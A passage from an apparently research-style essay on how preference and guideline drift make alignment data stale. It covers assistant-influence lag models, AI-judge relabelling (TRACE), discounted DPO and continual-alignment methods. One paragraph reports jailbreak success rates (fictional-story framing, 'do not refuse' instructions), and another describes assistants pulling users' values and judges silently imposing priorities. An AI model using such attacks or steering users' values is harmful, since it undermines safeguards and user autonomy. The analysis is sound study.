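| $\lambda$ | How fast $M$ moves towards $V$ | 0.1 |
| $\alpha$ | How strongly the assistant pulls the user towards $M$ | 0.1 |
| $w$ | How strongly experience pulls the user towards $E$ | 0.05 |

If we leave out the influence of other people and random changes of mind, the equations are

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = \lambda(V-M), \qquad \frac{dV}{dt} = w(E-V) + \alpha(M-V)$$

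Suppose $E$ moves in one direction at a steady speed $v$. Eventually the user and the assistant also move at speed $v$, with the user behind $E$ and the assistant behind the user. The assistant's speed is $\lambda$ times its distance from the user, so $\lambda(V-M)=v$, which gives the gap of $v/\lambda$ mentioned earlier. With $v=0.002$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the gap is 0.02, or ten steps. With $\lambda=0.01$, it is 0.2, or a hundred steps.

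The user also has to move at speed $v$, while the assistant pulls backwards with a strength of $\alpha v/\lambda$. Experience has to make up for both:

$$w(E-V) = v + \frac{\alpha v}{\lambda} \quad\Rightarrow\quad E-V = \frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

| Influence $\alpha$ | Learning rate $\lambda$ | Assistant's distance behind the user | User's distance behind the environment |
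|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.44 |

The first three assistants are equally close to their users, but those users are at very different distances from $E$. A developer that checked only whether assistants match their users would miss this effect.

In the simulations, $E$ takes steps in random directions instead of moving steadily one way. These steps partly cancel, so the formula probably overstates the lag there. If the user's own values took random steps of 0.002, the typical gap at $\lambda=0.1$ would be about 0.005 rather than 0.02.

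Raising $\lambda$ shortens the lag but also makes the assistant react more to passing moods and misunderstandings. *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (2021) derives this trade-off for a common family of learning methods. Larger adjustments reduce the error from drift but increase the error from noise, so no size of adjustment removes both. *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization* (2026) and *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) reach the same conclusion in related settings.

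In the assistant model, for example, if drift is steady and each reading of the user's values has a random error of about 0.05, the assistant's typical total error is 0.023 at $\lambda=0.1$ and 0.019 at $\lambda=0.2$, but 0.05 at $\lambda=1$, where each new reading fully replaces the old estimate. Noise on this scale is realistic for human judgments, since participants in Keswani and colleagues' study often contradicted themselves on repeated questions.

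### How far the model applies to annotation rounds

In both calculations, the gap is the speed of change multiplied by the average age of the information. That age is $1/\lambda$ steps for the assistant and $L+T/2$ for annotation rounds, which is nine months with yearly rounds and a three-month lag. If a step were a month, those rounds would correspond to a $\lambda$ of about 0.11, close to the usual setting.

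The comparison is only an analogy. The assistant sees its user's values at every step at no cost, whereas a developer gets new labels in batches, from annotators who stand in for the users. The model also assumes an environment with one best set of values for each group, and it treats any movement away from that set as a loss. Annotation has no equivalent standard, because guidelines reflect what a company wants, which may not be what would serve people best. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't distinguish a useful change in norms from a harmful one, so it doesn't settle whether value lock-in is always bad. Their simulated population also doesn't age or have children, so the model leaves out changes in opinion that come from younger people replacing older ones.

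Assistants may still influence annotators as they do users. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. If annotators use last year's model every day, opinions in its output could influence this year's labels. The developer would then measure less drift than would have occurred without the model, and might wrongly conclude that its existing labels were still current.

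A similar problem appears when Tomašev and colleagues let institutions follow public opinion. Strong AI influence makes people change more slowly, which in turn slows the institutions. If institutions respond to people as quickly as people respond to experience, the model's formula implies that the environment moves at half the speed of the outside pressure for change when there is no AI influence, and at a third of the pressure's speed with the usual settings. A small gap could therefore mean that society has slowed down rather than that the assistants have caught up.

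### Sudden changes

Tomašev and colleagues also simulate sudden shocks, in which $E$ jumps to a new position. They measure how long the population takes to regain 90% of its earlier utility. Utility measures how well the values of people, and of the assistants acting for them, fit people's conditions. After a jump of 0.8, recovery takes longer as $\alpha$ increases. It is much slower when $\alpha$ is above 0.25 and $\lambda$ is below 0.1, because a strong influence then pulls people towards a very old picture of themselves.

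The table gives a rough estimate of the size of this effect, based on the model's equations. It shows how many steps the slowest part of the recovery takes to shrink to 37% of its starting size when $w=0.05$. Without any AI influence, a user needs 20 steps.

| | $\lambda = 0.01$ | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0.1$ | 314 | 46 | 24 |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 1,118 | 128 | 41 |

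In another simulation, $E$ jumps by 1.5 after 30 steps. People weakly influenced by AI ($\alpha=0.1$) recover quickly, while those strongly influenced ($\alpha=0.5$) stay far from $E$ and keep using their assistants. Tomašev and colleagues describe the second group as trapped, which seems too strong because they also prove that the effects of any one shock eventually fade. The simulation lasts only 150 steps. According to the equations, with the usual values of $\lambda$ and $w$, the strongly influenced group ends at about 37% of its original distance from $E$ and is still moving closer, while the weakly influenced group ends at about 6%.

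The proposed remedy is an assistant that reduces its influence when the user falls behind $E$. In the simulation, this frees the user, but if $\lambda$ stays low, the assistant keeps its old picture and later pulls the user back. Raising $\lambda$ at the same time largely solves the problem. A real assistant couldn't measure its user's distance from an ideal set of values, so it would need a substitute signal, which the model doesn't include.

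For annotation rounds, it is less obvious that sudden changes are harder than slow ones. If 4% of labels go stale on one random day each year, the average gap is 3%, the same as for steady drift of 4% a year. Dasari's scheduled retraining, which left models fixed between updates, also did about as well after one abrupt change (70.3% accuracy) as during a gradual one (71.2%). Accuracy was much lower (56.0%) when the correct answers kept switching back and forth.

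The average gap can understate the harm, though. Rewriting a rule on mental health may make nearly every answer to anxious users wrong at once, while the overall gap rises by only a few points. Harm may also grow faster than the gap. If it grows with the square of the gap, a 10% gap for one month does ten times as much harm as a 1% gap for ten months.

Waiting for the next scheduled round after a sudden change leaves labels out of date for longer. Suppose a new guideline reverses 10% of labels, and the developer has yearly rounds and a three-month lag. If the developer starts an extra round immediately, the 10% gap lasts three months. If it waits, the gap lasts nine months on average.

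Systems that try to detect change automatically can waste these extra rounds. In Dasari's simulations, one system retrained whenever errors passed a threshold and often used up its budget on random fluctuations before anything had changed. Another used a stricter statistical test and mostly missed gradual change. The fixed schedule did better than both systems on abrupt and gradual change. But a company knows when it changes its own rules, so it could run an extra round for each major change and keep a schedule for unannounced drift.

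The company can also start collecting labels before a new guideline takes effect. If it does so three months ahead, it can release the updated model the day the rule takes effect and avoid the gap. OpenAI already tries to write its Model Spec for up to three months ahead. Developers can't prepare this way for a change in public opinion or a crisis that nobody expected.

### When the gap keeps growing

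If human goals drift at a steady rate, the gap between those goals and the annotations keeps growing only if the developer stops re-annotating. If the drift speeds up, the gap grows too, even when the developer re-annotates on schedule.

In the assistant model, people can also fall further behind because they learn about the world through their assistants. Tomašev and colleagues assume that a share $\phi$ of what the user learns about current conditions comes from the assistant's outdated information. With the usual settings, the user's distance behind $E$ is 0.08 when $\phi$ is 0, 0.18 when it is 0.5, and 0.98 when it is 0.9. The distance grows without limit as $\phi$ approaches 1.

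The most practical danger for annotation is a backlog. If pairs go stale faster than annotators can relabel them, the number of stale pairs rises every year, however often the developer releases a model. At 4% annual drift, 4,000 pairs in a dataset of 100,000 go stale each year. Collecting three new labels for each pair, at five minutes per label, would take 1,000 hours, or about half a year's work for one person. A dataset of 10 million pairs would need about 50 full-time annotators. These figures assume that the developer knows which pairs are stale. If it has to relabel the whole dataset every year to find them, it needs 25 times as many people.

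## Relabelling old data with an AI judge

Clearing the yearly backlog in a dataset of 10 million pairs would take about 50 annotators, unless a model can do the work. In AI feedback, a language model judges one or more responses to a prompt against written criteria. Developers already train on such labels, including those in UltraFeedback. If a model can also judge old pairs by a new guideline, then the fourth premise, that restoring the fit requires new human labels, is at least too strong.

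*Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes a shift in how platforms moderate content. They used to turn their guidelines into a labelled dataset and train a classifier on it. A platform that instead gives the guidelines directly to a language model can respond to a policy change by editing the prompt. AI relabelling applies the same idea to old training data. At the one cent per pair assumed earlier for screening, it would cost a small fraction of what human labels do.

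### How TRACE sorts old pairs

TRACE, a method proposed by Sen Sharma and colleagues, is a detailed attempt to relabel old data with an AI judge. It starts from an already aligned model, the preference pairs used to align it, and a new written policy. It uses the old pairs instead of sampling the model's current answers because those answers are only a noisy indication of the preferences that shaped the model.

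A stronger model (GPT-4o in the published code) checks separately whether each response in a pair complies with the new written policy. The two results determine what happens to the pair.

| Old winner | Old loser | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the new policy | Complies | Invert: swap the labels |
| Breaks the new policy | Breaks the new policy | Punish: make both responses less likely |
| Complies | Complies or breaks it | Retain: keep the model close to its old behaviour |

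In the anxiety pair, the refusal was preferred under the old guideline. It breaks the new guideline, "give careful, supportive advice", while the coping advice complies, so TRACE inverts the pair.

When both responses in a pair break the new policy, TRACE penalizes both. Swapping the labels whenever the old winner breaks the policy would be simpler, but it assumes that the other response complies. Sen Sharma and colleagues call this assumption the False Dichotomy Problem. Suppose that in another old pair, the refusal beat an answer telling the user to stop taking their medication. The refusal is now wrong, but the other answer is still dangerous, and swapping the labels would train the model to give it.

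The result also depends on whether the new policy requires a behaviour or only permits it. The policy that Sen Sharma and colleagues tested on PKU-SafeRLHF makes mental health content "acceptable" if it has a therapeutic framing, suitable caveats and an educational purpose. A judge could reasonably decide that a polite refusal with a referral still complies. TRACE would then retain the anxiety pair and train the model to stay close to its old refusal. Under another clause, the model should offer constructive alternatives on sensitive topics where possible, which might lead the judge to the opposite verdict. A company that wants its model to start helping anxious users should therefore require this in its policy, because permitting it may not change the model's behaviour.

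### From verdicts to training

For inverted pairs, TRACE uses the DPO loss with the labels swapped. The reference model is the old aligned model, so every inverted pair starts with a loss of 0.69, however strongly the old model favours the refusal. Suppose the old model gives the refusal 99 times as often as the advice. With $\beta$ at 0.3, as in the published example, lowering the loss to 0.41 multiplies the odds of advice over refusal by ten. The trained model would still refuse about ten times as often as it gave the advice, so inverting a pair doesn't guarantee that the answer changes.

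Punished pairs have no good response to learn from, so the loss only pushes both responses down:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{punish}} = -\log \sigma\big(-\beta\, h(y_w)\big) - \log \sigma\big(-\beta\, h(y_l)\big)$$

As before, $h(y)$ measures how much more or less probable a response has become since training began. The loss doesn't determine what the model should say instead, so the model could shift to another bad answer. TRACE can therefore have a stronger model write a compliant answer, then train the original model to prefer it to the answer first labelled as better. Sen Sharma and colleagues used such corrections in the preprint without having people check them, and warn that the stronger model's own values may influence the answers.

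For retained pairs, a penalty keeps the model's word-by-word probabilities on the old winner close to the old model's. The penalty is meant to stop the update from damaging behaviour that people still want.

TRACE also gives some conflicts more weight than others. For each pair, it calculates a gradient, which describes how training on that pair would change the model's parameters. It then compares this with the gradient for a small reference batch that represents the new policy:

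$$w_i = \langle g_{\text{batch}},\, g_i \rangle$$

The result is large if the two gradients point the same way and negative if they point in opposite directions. Suppose three pairs score 0.8, 0.2 and −0.5. The published version replaces the negative score with zero and scales the others to add up to one, so the weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The preprint's algorithm kept negative weights, which could train the model towards answers the algorithm was supposed to punish. The theory behind the weights also requires measuring how the gradient changes, which takes far too much computation for a model with billions of parameters. TRACE simplifies this by assuming that the loss curves equally in every direction.

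The final loss adds the parts together, with $\alpha$ setting the strength of the penalty on retained pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TRACE}} = \sum_{\text{invert}} w_i\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{invert},i} + \sum_{\text{punish}} w_i\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{punish},i} + \alpha \sum_{\text{retain}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain},j}$$

Sen Sharma and colleagues call the reference batch "gold-standard", but it comes from the same AI verdicts as everything else. About a third of the batch is retained pairs and another third is inverted pairs. For the rest, the algorithm combines the prompt from a punished pair with a compliant response drawn at random from the dataset, so the response may answer an unrelated question. If the judge consistently misreads a rule, the mistake affects both the reference batch and the pairs, so the weights may reinforce it.

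### What the experiments found

Sen Sharma and colleagues tested TRACE on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and the 30,000 prompts in SynthValueBench, a synthetic benchmark. For each synthetic prompt, GPT-4o wrote one response that followed an old policy and one that broke it. The new policy kept the rules on fraud and copyright, allowed harsh personal criticism when a user asks for it, and banned any discussion of alternative medicine. People checked 500 of the synthetic pairs.

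The experiments compared TRACE with U2A, an unlearning method that only suppresses unwanted answers, and with full retraining, which applied DPO to a complete set of relabelled pairs. Human raters saw one anonymous answer from each and picked the one that best followed the new policy. On PKU-SafeRLHF, TRACE beat U2A in 81.8% of comparisons, and full retraining beat TRACE in 68.2%. On the synthetic benchmark, the figures were 85.3% and 74.6%.

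The project page for the published version of *TRACE* (Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues, 2026) claims that the method closes "81.8% of the gap" between U2A and full retraining. This is a misreading of the win rate. If we convert the preprint's win rates into Bradley-Terry scores, TRACE closes between 60% and 79% of the gap on PKU-SafeRLHF, depending on which comparisons we use, which is still a large improvement over unlearning.

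The preprint also doesn't explain how the human study derived pairwise win rates from raters' picks of the best of three answers, which don't rank the other two. Its description of the study says that TRACE moves a model from the new policy back to the old one, although the raters judged answers by the new one. This is probably a mistake in the write-up, since the published code relabels pairs towards the new policy.

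The published version adds a comparison with plain relabelling, which uses DPO to train on AI-relabelled pairs without TRACE's other steps. Sen Sharma and colleagues report that, with Llama and 20,000 pairs, 70.7% of answers followed the new policy after training with TRACE, against 52.2% after plain relabelling. TRACE did better with 5,000 pairs (55.9%) than plain relabelling did with 20,000. The results for Gemma were similar.

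However, plain relabelling may have been an unusually weak baseline. When both responses in a pair break the new policy, the published code keeps their old order. If the comparison model trained on those pairs, it was still learning to prefer an answer that breaks the policy. Dropping those pairs might have narrowed the gap.

Removing parts of TRACE helps show what each contributes. Without the weights, agreement with the new policy fell from 70.7% to 62.8%. Punishing all the pairs instead of sorting them reduced agreement to 58.1%. Removing the penalty on retained pairs raised agreement slightly, to 71.5%, but lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 70.2 to 64.1. Full TRACE mostly preserved the models' general abilities, although the score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell from 81.4 to 78.2.

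The update was much less robust when users tried to get around it. Hiding a harmful request inside a fictional story worked 27.3% of the time against TRACE, 24.6% against U2A and 11.3% against full retraining. The attack succeeded more than twice as often against TRACE as against full retraining, although a caption in the preprint calls TRACE's resistance "nearly indistinguishable" from that of full retraining. Adding an instruction not to refuse worked 19.7% of the time against TRACE and 12.8% against full retraining.

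The next table shows which figures come from which version. The published column covers the project page and the code page.

| Result | Preprint (2025) | Published version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Raters prefer TRACE to U2A, PKU-SafeRLHF | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| Raters prefer full retraining to TRACE, PKU-SafeRLHF | 68.2% | Not listed |
| Agreement with new policy: TRACE and plain relabelling, Llama, 20,000 pairs | Not listed | 70.7% and 52.2% |
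| Agreement with new policy: TRACE and full retraining | 70.2% and 100% (synthetic benchmark) | 70.2% and 73.8% (label-noise test) |
| Fictional-story attack succeeds: TRACE and full retraining | 27.3% and 11.3% | 27.3% and 11.3% |

Full retraining probably scores 100% in the preprint by definition, because the retrained model represented the new policy. TRACE's 73.8% is more informative and suggests that it comes fairly close to full retraining.

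### What the "gold standard" was

Human annotators didn't make the new labels used for full retraining. In the preprint, Sen Sharma and colleagues applied programmed changes to the existing PKU-SafeRLHF labels. In the published code, GPT-4o relabels the pairs. The experiments therefore show that TRACE comes close to full retraining on automatic labels. They don't show how close automatic labels come to human ones, and the fourth premise depends on that.

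GPT-4o also scored the final answers for agreement with the new policy. If it labelled therapeutic framings incorrectly, the trained model would learn the error and then score well for repeating it. The human raters provide a more independent check, but they compared only models trained on automatic judgments. A stronger test would include a model trained on human labels made under the new policy.

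Sen Sharma and colleagues tested the effect of judge mistakes by flipping 20% of the triage labels. Agreement fell from 70.2% to 61.5% for TRACE and from 73.8% to 62.4% for full retraining. But flipped labels scattered through a dataset partly cancel out, whereas a judge that misreads one rule will make the same mistake on every pair the rule affects, as the annotators did when most of them misread "careful".

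TRACE needs the original preference data, which a company that builds on another developer's model may not have. The preprint also assumes a formal statement of the old policy, and suggests that developers of older models could reconstruct one from the models' answers. Above all, the new policy has to be clear enough for yes-or-no verdicts. The one tested on PKU-SafeRLHF sorts harms into four priority levels but doesn't explain how a harm's level should affect the verdict, so GPT-4o had to infer this.

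### How well AI judges apply a new rule

AI judges often agree with people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a finding that strong judges matched human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks. According to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, though reliability varied with the task and the annotators' expertise. But a model can reach this level of agreement by relying on preferences it learned in training, so these results don't show whether its verdicts would change if the labelling rule changed.

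Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested this by swapping the definitions of labels in three collections of political texts, as if a guideline defined "praise" as criticism and "criticism" as praise. The models rarely followed the new definitions, and standard fine-tuning strengthened the original meanings. Giving the models examples that matched the new definitions helped substantially. A company might well keep a word such as "harmful" in its guideline and change what it covers, though few would reverse a word's meaning, as this test deliberately did.

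AI judges do respond somewhat to more realistic rule changes. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models annotate the same texts, varying only the definition in the prompt. It also paraphrased some definitions to separate the effect of a new rule from that of new wording. Changing the definition changed the annotations, including when the new definition was a dataset provider's own revision, but the changed annotations were not necessarily correct.

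In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) tried to measure correctness. They had GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-7B judge the same texts by different criteria, including harmful intent and usable instructions for causing harm. A user who asks how to kill someone and get away with it shows harmful intent but gives no instructions, yet Llama marked the question unsafe under both criteria.

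When these two criteria required different verdicts, the models got both right between 6% and 53% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. On a set of real conversations with chatbots, all four scored 17% or less, while random guessing would get both right 25% of the time. The models usually did better when one of the criteria was about offensive wording.

The reference labels in this test came from a formula applied to GPT-4.1's ratings of each text, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. Zhang and colleagues had five people check 200 examples, and the majority verdict matched the reference label 84% of the time for intent and 98% for instructions. If errors in the two labels are independent, both would be right about 82% of the time, so bad labels can't explain most of the failures. Models newer than the four tested may do better.

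A judge trained to apply the old rule may be a particularly poor choice for applying the new one. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trained image-safety models under one of five policies and tested them under all five. One model learned to call everything safe and scored 0% under the other four policies. *RewardAnything* (2025) instead trains reward models to score responses by whatever written principle they receive, including ones they haven't seen before.

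### Rules that don't decide the case

A judge can also return a confident verdict when the guideline doesn't determine one. Suppose one answer to an anxious user is more careful and another is more supportive. A guideline that asks for both qualities without ranking them doesn't settle which answer is better. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "silent value completion" for cases where a judge picks a winner anyway without stating the extra assumption it needed.

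One study gave six open models exact scores for two responses on five criteria and told them to withhold a verdict whenever each response was better on at least one criterion. The models handled every clear case correctly, but picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicting cases. Many of these choices changed when the two responses swapped places. The 577 that didn't change all favoured the response that won on more criteria, although the instructions had explicitly banned choosing a winner that way.

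Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, made almost none of these errors, with two violations in 9,720 judgments. But they can't supply a priority that the guideline leaves out. When GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model, judged real text under criteria with no stated priorities, it did not state which priority it had assumed in 29.8% of conflicts. A developer that relabels thousands of pairs this way could adopt the judge's priorities without noticing.

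Small changes in how instructions are presented can also change an AI judge's labels. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of a rating scale while keeping the description of each level, and no judge it tested was fully immune. *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that minor rewording of a moderation policy can alter decisions about the same content. If a company rewrites its guideline for clarity as well as substance, some of the reversed labels may result from the rewording alone.

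Replacing the judge can have a similar effect. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that a newer judge may score the same work higher or lower under the same standard. It recommends testing a new judge on a fixed set of examples before using it. A developer that changes its guideline and its judge together could run the new judge under the old guideline on a sample of pairs to see which reversals come from the judge.

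Using several AI judges is only a partial solution, because agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it seems. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

### What people still have to supply

TRACE begins after someone has noticed a change and written it down. The old pairs contain no evidence that people have since changed their minds, so a judge given only those pairs and the old guideline has no basis for reversing any labels. For example, users might come to find breathing exercises patronizing. Until the company learns this and revises its guideline, an AI judge will probably keep marking answers that suggest them as supportive.

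A model could help draft the revised guideline, but its own standards may shape the draft. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) found that when models revise the rubric used to grade their own family, the rubric can come to reflect that family's standard. It also cites an experiment in which edits that kept a rubric's criteria and passed the usual checks shifted a judge's preferences by up to 27.9%. The shift carried over into models trained on those judgments.

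The judge relies on its own training to interpret vague words such as "careful" and "respectful", and that training can also be out of date. If people now mean something different by "respectful", a guideline that uses the word without explaining it will produce labels based on the older meaning. The models that Daryani and colleagues tested had trouble reproducing changes in public values even when the prompt included the year. Detailed rules and recent examples leave less for the judge to interpret, but people have to write the rules and choose the examples.

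AI relabelling is better suited to prescriptive labels, which apply a rule, than to descriptive ones, which record people's opinions. The judge can work out a prescriptive label at least partly from the new rule. With descriptive labels, it can only predict what people would say now, and the developer has to ask some of them to check whether the prediction is right.

Even with a written rule, people still need to label some examples. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) found that guidelines written for people had to be revised before a model could use them well. The model's F1 score, which is 1 when it finds all the correct labels and adds no wrong ones, rose from 0.36 to 0.58 after the revision. But the revision relied on existing reference labels, and a new guideline has none until people make them.

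If a new rule is clearly written, making old data fit it probably takes hundreds or thousands of new human labels instead of hundreds of thousands. Suppose an AI judge has relabelled 20,000 pairs, and people check 200 of those it reversed and 200 of those it left alone. With three labels per pair at $1 each, the check costs $1,200. If people agree with the judge 80% of the time in each group, the margin of error for each is about six percentage points. The developer should compare that agreement rate with how often people agree with each other, which was only 70% to 83% in the study by Zhang and colleagues. A check of this size could reveal that the judge often misreads the new rule, but it could easily miss a mistake confined to one rare topic.

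## Updating a model without relabelling the whole dataset

An AI judge has to go through the old dataset pair by pair, so the developer must have kept it. Other methods leave the old labels as they are. A developer can give recent feedback more influence, state its goals in a text the model reads, or keep a smaller judge up to date and use it to guide a stronger model.

### Giving old labels less weight

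Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, changed DPO so that a label counts for less as it ages. Their method, non-stationary DPO, adds one factor to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NS}} = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\, \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_{w,i}) - h(y_{l,i})]\big)$$

$T$ is the current time step, $t_i$ is the step at which an annotator made label $i$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The newest labels come from step $T-1$ and have weight 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a label loses half its weight in about 14 steps and 92% of it in 50. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

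This example uses the earlier mixture of 900 old labels, 90% of which favour response A, and 100 new ones, 20% of which favour it. It assumes that ten labels arrived per step, so people changed their minds ten steps ago. The last column shows how many equally weighted labels would give an equally precise estimate on a question where nobody changed their mind.

| $\gamma$ | Fitted preference for A | Effective number of labels on an unchanged question |
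|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 83% | 1,000 |
| 0.95 | 62% | 385 |
| 0.9 | 44% | 190 |
| 0.8 | 28% | 90 |

A lower $\gamma$ brings the model closer to what people now want, but it discards good information about preferences that have not changed. On a question where 80% of people have always preferred A, for example, the sampling error rises from 1.3 percentage points with ordinary DPO to 4.2 points at $\gamma = 0.8$.

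Son and colleagues derive a value for $\gamma$ from the total amount of drift, which a developer seldom knows in advance. In one test, they set $\gamma$ from the date of a change they had built into the data themselves, but nobody can date a gradual shift in opinion that precisely. Their formula gives about 0.91 for a change 50 steps ago and 0.76 for one 20 steps ago.

They tested the method on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. In one experiment, the preferred answers to questions about global issues moved gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. The discounted model identified the currently preferred answer more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the time step to the prompt, so that the model could learn to use the date, made no meaningful difference.

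In another experiment, one reward model labelled the pairs up to a certain step and a different one labelled them afterwards. When the change was recent and reversed nearly all the labels, discounting raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. When the two reward models disagreed on 70% of the pairs or fewer, discounting did about as well as ordinary DPO. A new guideline that reversed a tenth of the labels would be far below that level, although an average over all topics could hide an improvement on the affected ones. Discounting also did no visible harm when preferences stayed the same. But all of the drift was simulated, not observed in real people.

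### Forgetting only what has changed

Applying a single discount to every preference assumes that all of them are equally likely to be out of date. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, point out that someone who used to want concise answers and now wants detailed ones still wants them to be accurate. Their system is designed to forget the preference for concise answers and keep the preference for accurate ones. It is a small network, with about 100,000 parameters, that predicts how a user will rate several candidate answers and chooses one to show. The language models that write the answers stay the same.

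The network also tracks how uncertain it is about different combinations of user and answer features. In earlier systems of this kind, each rating lowers the uncertainty about similar cases, so the system eventually stops trying alternatives there, even if the user's taste later changes. PEARL raises the uncertainty again when a rating is surprising, but only for the features involved. A rating counts as surprising if the prediction error is larger than the user's recent average error $\varepsilon$, which the system updates after each rating:

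$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}} = 0.3\,\varepsilon_{\text{old}} + 0.7\,|\text{rating} - \text{prediction}|$$

Suppose the average error is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the system predicts a rating of 0.8 for a short answer, but the user gives it 0.4. The error of 0.4 is well above average, so the uncertainty about short answers grows and $\varepsilon$ rises to 0.31. The higher $\varepsilon$ makes the system try more alternatives for this user until its predictions improve.

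The main test simulated changes in preference using PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models. At a moderate level of drift, PEARL scored 4 points higher than a system that always chose the answer with the best predicted rating. It beat methods that forget everything at the same rate by 3 to 10 points. Models that stopped learning did worse than choosing an answer at random.

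PEARL can still treat noise as drift. It triggered the update that restores uncertainty in about 40% of interactions, and many of those updates were presumably responses to ordinary variation in people's ratings. The participants studied by Keswani and colleagues often contradicted themselves on repeated questions, and a system like this would keep reopening questions on which such people hadn't really changed their minds. Choosing among existing answers also fails when none of them satisfies the new guideline, for example when every candidate refuses to help an anxious user.

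### Losing old values or being held back by them

Changing what the model itself writes takes further training, and training on new labels alone risks catastrophic forgetting, which damages earlier behaviour. In *CPPO*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on human judgments of summaries of Reddit posts about relationships. It agreed with people on 74.4% of test pairs. After further training on posts about other subjects, its agreement on relationship posts fell to 69.7%. With an existing method for protecting important parameters, it fell only to 72.0%.

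Their own method, CPPO, extends PPO and sets, for each answer, how much the model learns from it and how much it preserves. If the model is likely to give an answer and the new reward model scores it highly, CPPO strengthens both learning and preservation. If a likely answer gets a low score, CPPO strengthens learning and weakens preservation. In principle, this suits the anxiety pair well, because the old refusal would be a likely answer with a low score under the new guideline.

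*COPR* (2024) describes a method that keeps a sample of old data, usually 5%, and limits how far the model can move from the best solution to each earlier task. The limit becomes stricter when the model starts to forget. After training on question answering, summarization and film reviews in turn, the model averaged 0.774 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.700 without the limits. DPO with the same amount of old data averaged 0.758. Full retraining on all the old and new data scored slightly higher than COPR, at 0.786.

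Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LifeAlign*, combined two protections. Their loss concentrates on pairs that the model still gets wrong:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big(1-\sigma(r)\big)^2 \log \sigma(r)$$

Here $r$ is the model's preference for the response labelled as better, written $\beta[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]$ in the DPO loss. The factor in front shrinks as $r$ grows, so pairs the model has already learned have little further effect. The method also mixes stored old pairs into each new round of training. After each round, it compares the change in the model's parameters with those from earlier rounds and halves the part that overlaps.

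The model learned from six datasets in sequence. Li and colleagues measured backward transfer, the average change in performance on earlier tasks after the model learns later ones. LifeAlign scored +0.91 points, compared with −8.40 for CPPO and −13.36 for ordinary sequential training.

These experiments all added new subjects or tasks while people still wanted the earlier behaviour, so keeping it was always right. None reversed an old value. When a guideline reverses, the same protections can interfere with learning the new value. Suppose LifeAlign's store still contains the old anxiety pair, with the refusal marked as better. While the model prefers the refusal with $r = 2$, the factor multiplying the loss is about 0.014, so the pair has little effect. Once the model has learned to prefer the advice and $r$ falls to −2, the factor is about 0.78. The method then treats the change as forgetting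 and pushes the model back towards refusing.

Halving the overlap causes a similar problem. If earlier training moved the model two units towards refusal, undoing this takes a two-unit change in the opposite direction. That change overlaps completely with the earlier one, so the method keeps only half of it. Backward transfer would not reveal the failure, because a model that correctly reversed its behaviour would score lower on the old task.

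*Beyond Static Models* draws the same distinction between forgetting, where a model loses behaviour people still want, and conflict, where two norms are incompatible. It finds that most current methods deal only with forgetting. One suggestion is to put safety rules in a frozen part of the model and helpfulness in a small part that developers can update. This would protect the safety rules from accidental damage but also make them harder to revise. The anxiety guideline is about both safety and helpfulness, so it isn't obvious which part it belongs in.

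A developer can avoid some of the conflict by removing stale pairs from the store before training. People still have to decide which old values the model should keep, and the algorithm cannot work this out from the labels alone.

### Asking users again later

Recent feedback can also mislead if people give it too early. An answer about flights may look good until the user tries to book one. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose collecting a second judgment after the user has acted on an answer. They built BITE, a browser extension that looks for chatbot conversations on nine subjects, including travel, shopping and job applications.

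After such a conversation, BITE prompts the user to rate it for accuracy, trustworthiness and other qualities. If BITE later detects a related event, such as an email confirming a booking, it prompts the user to say whether the conversation influenced the decision and whether they would now rate the conversation differently. The browsing history between the two events stays on the user's computer unless they choose to share it.

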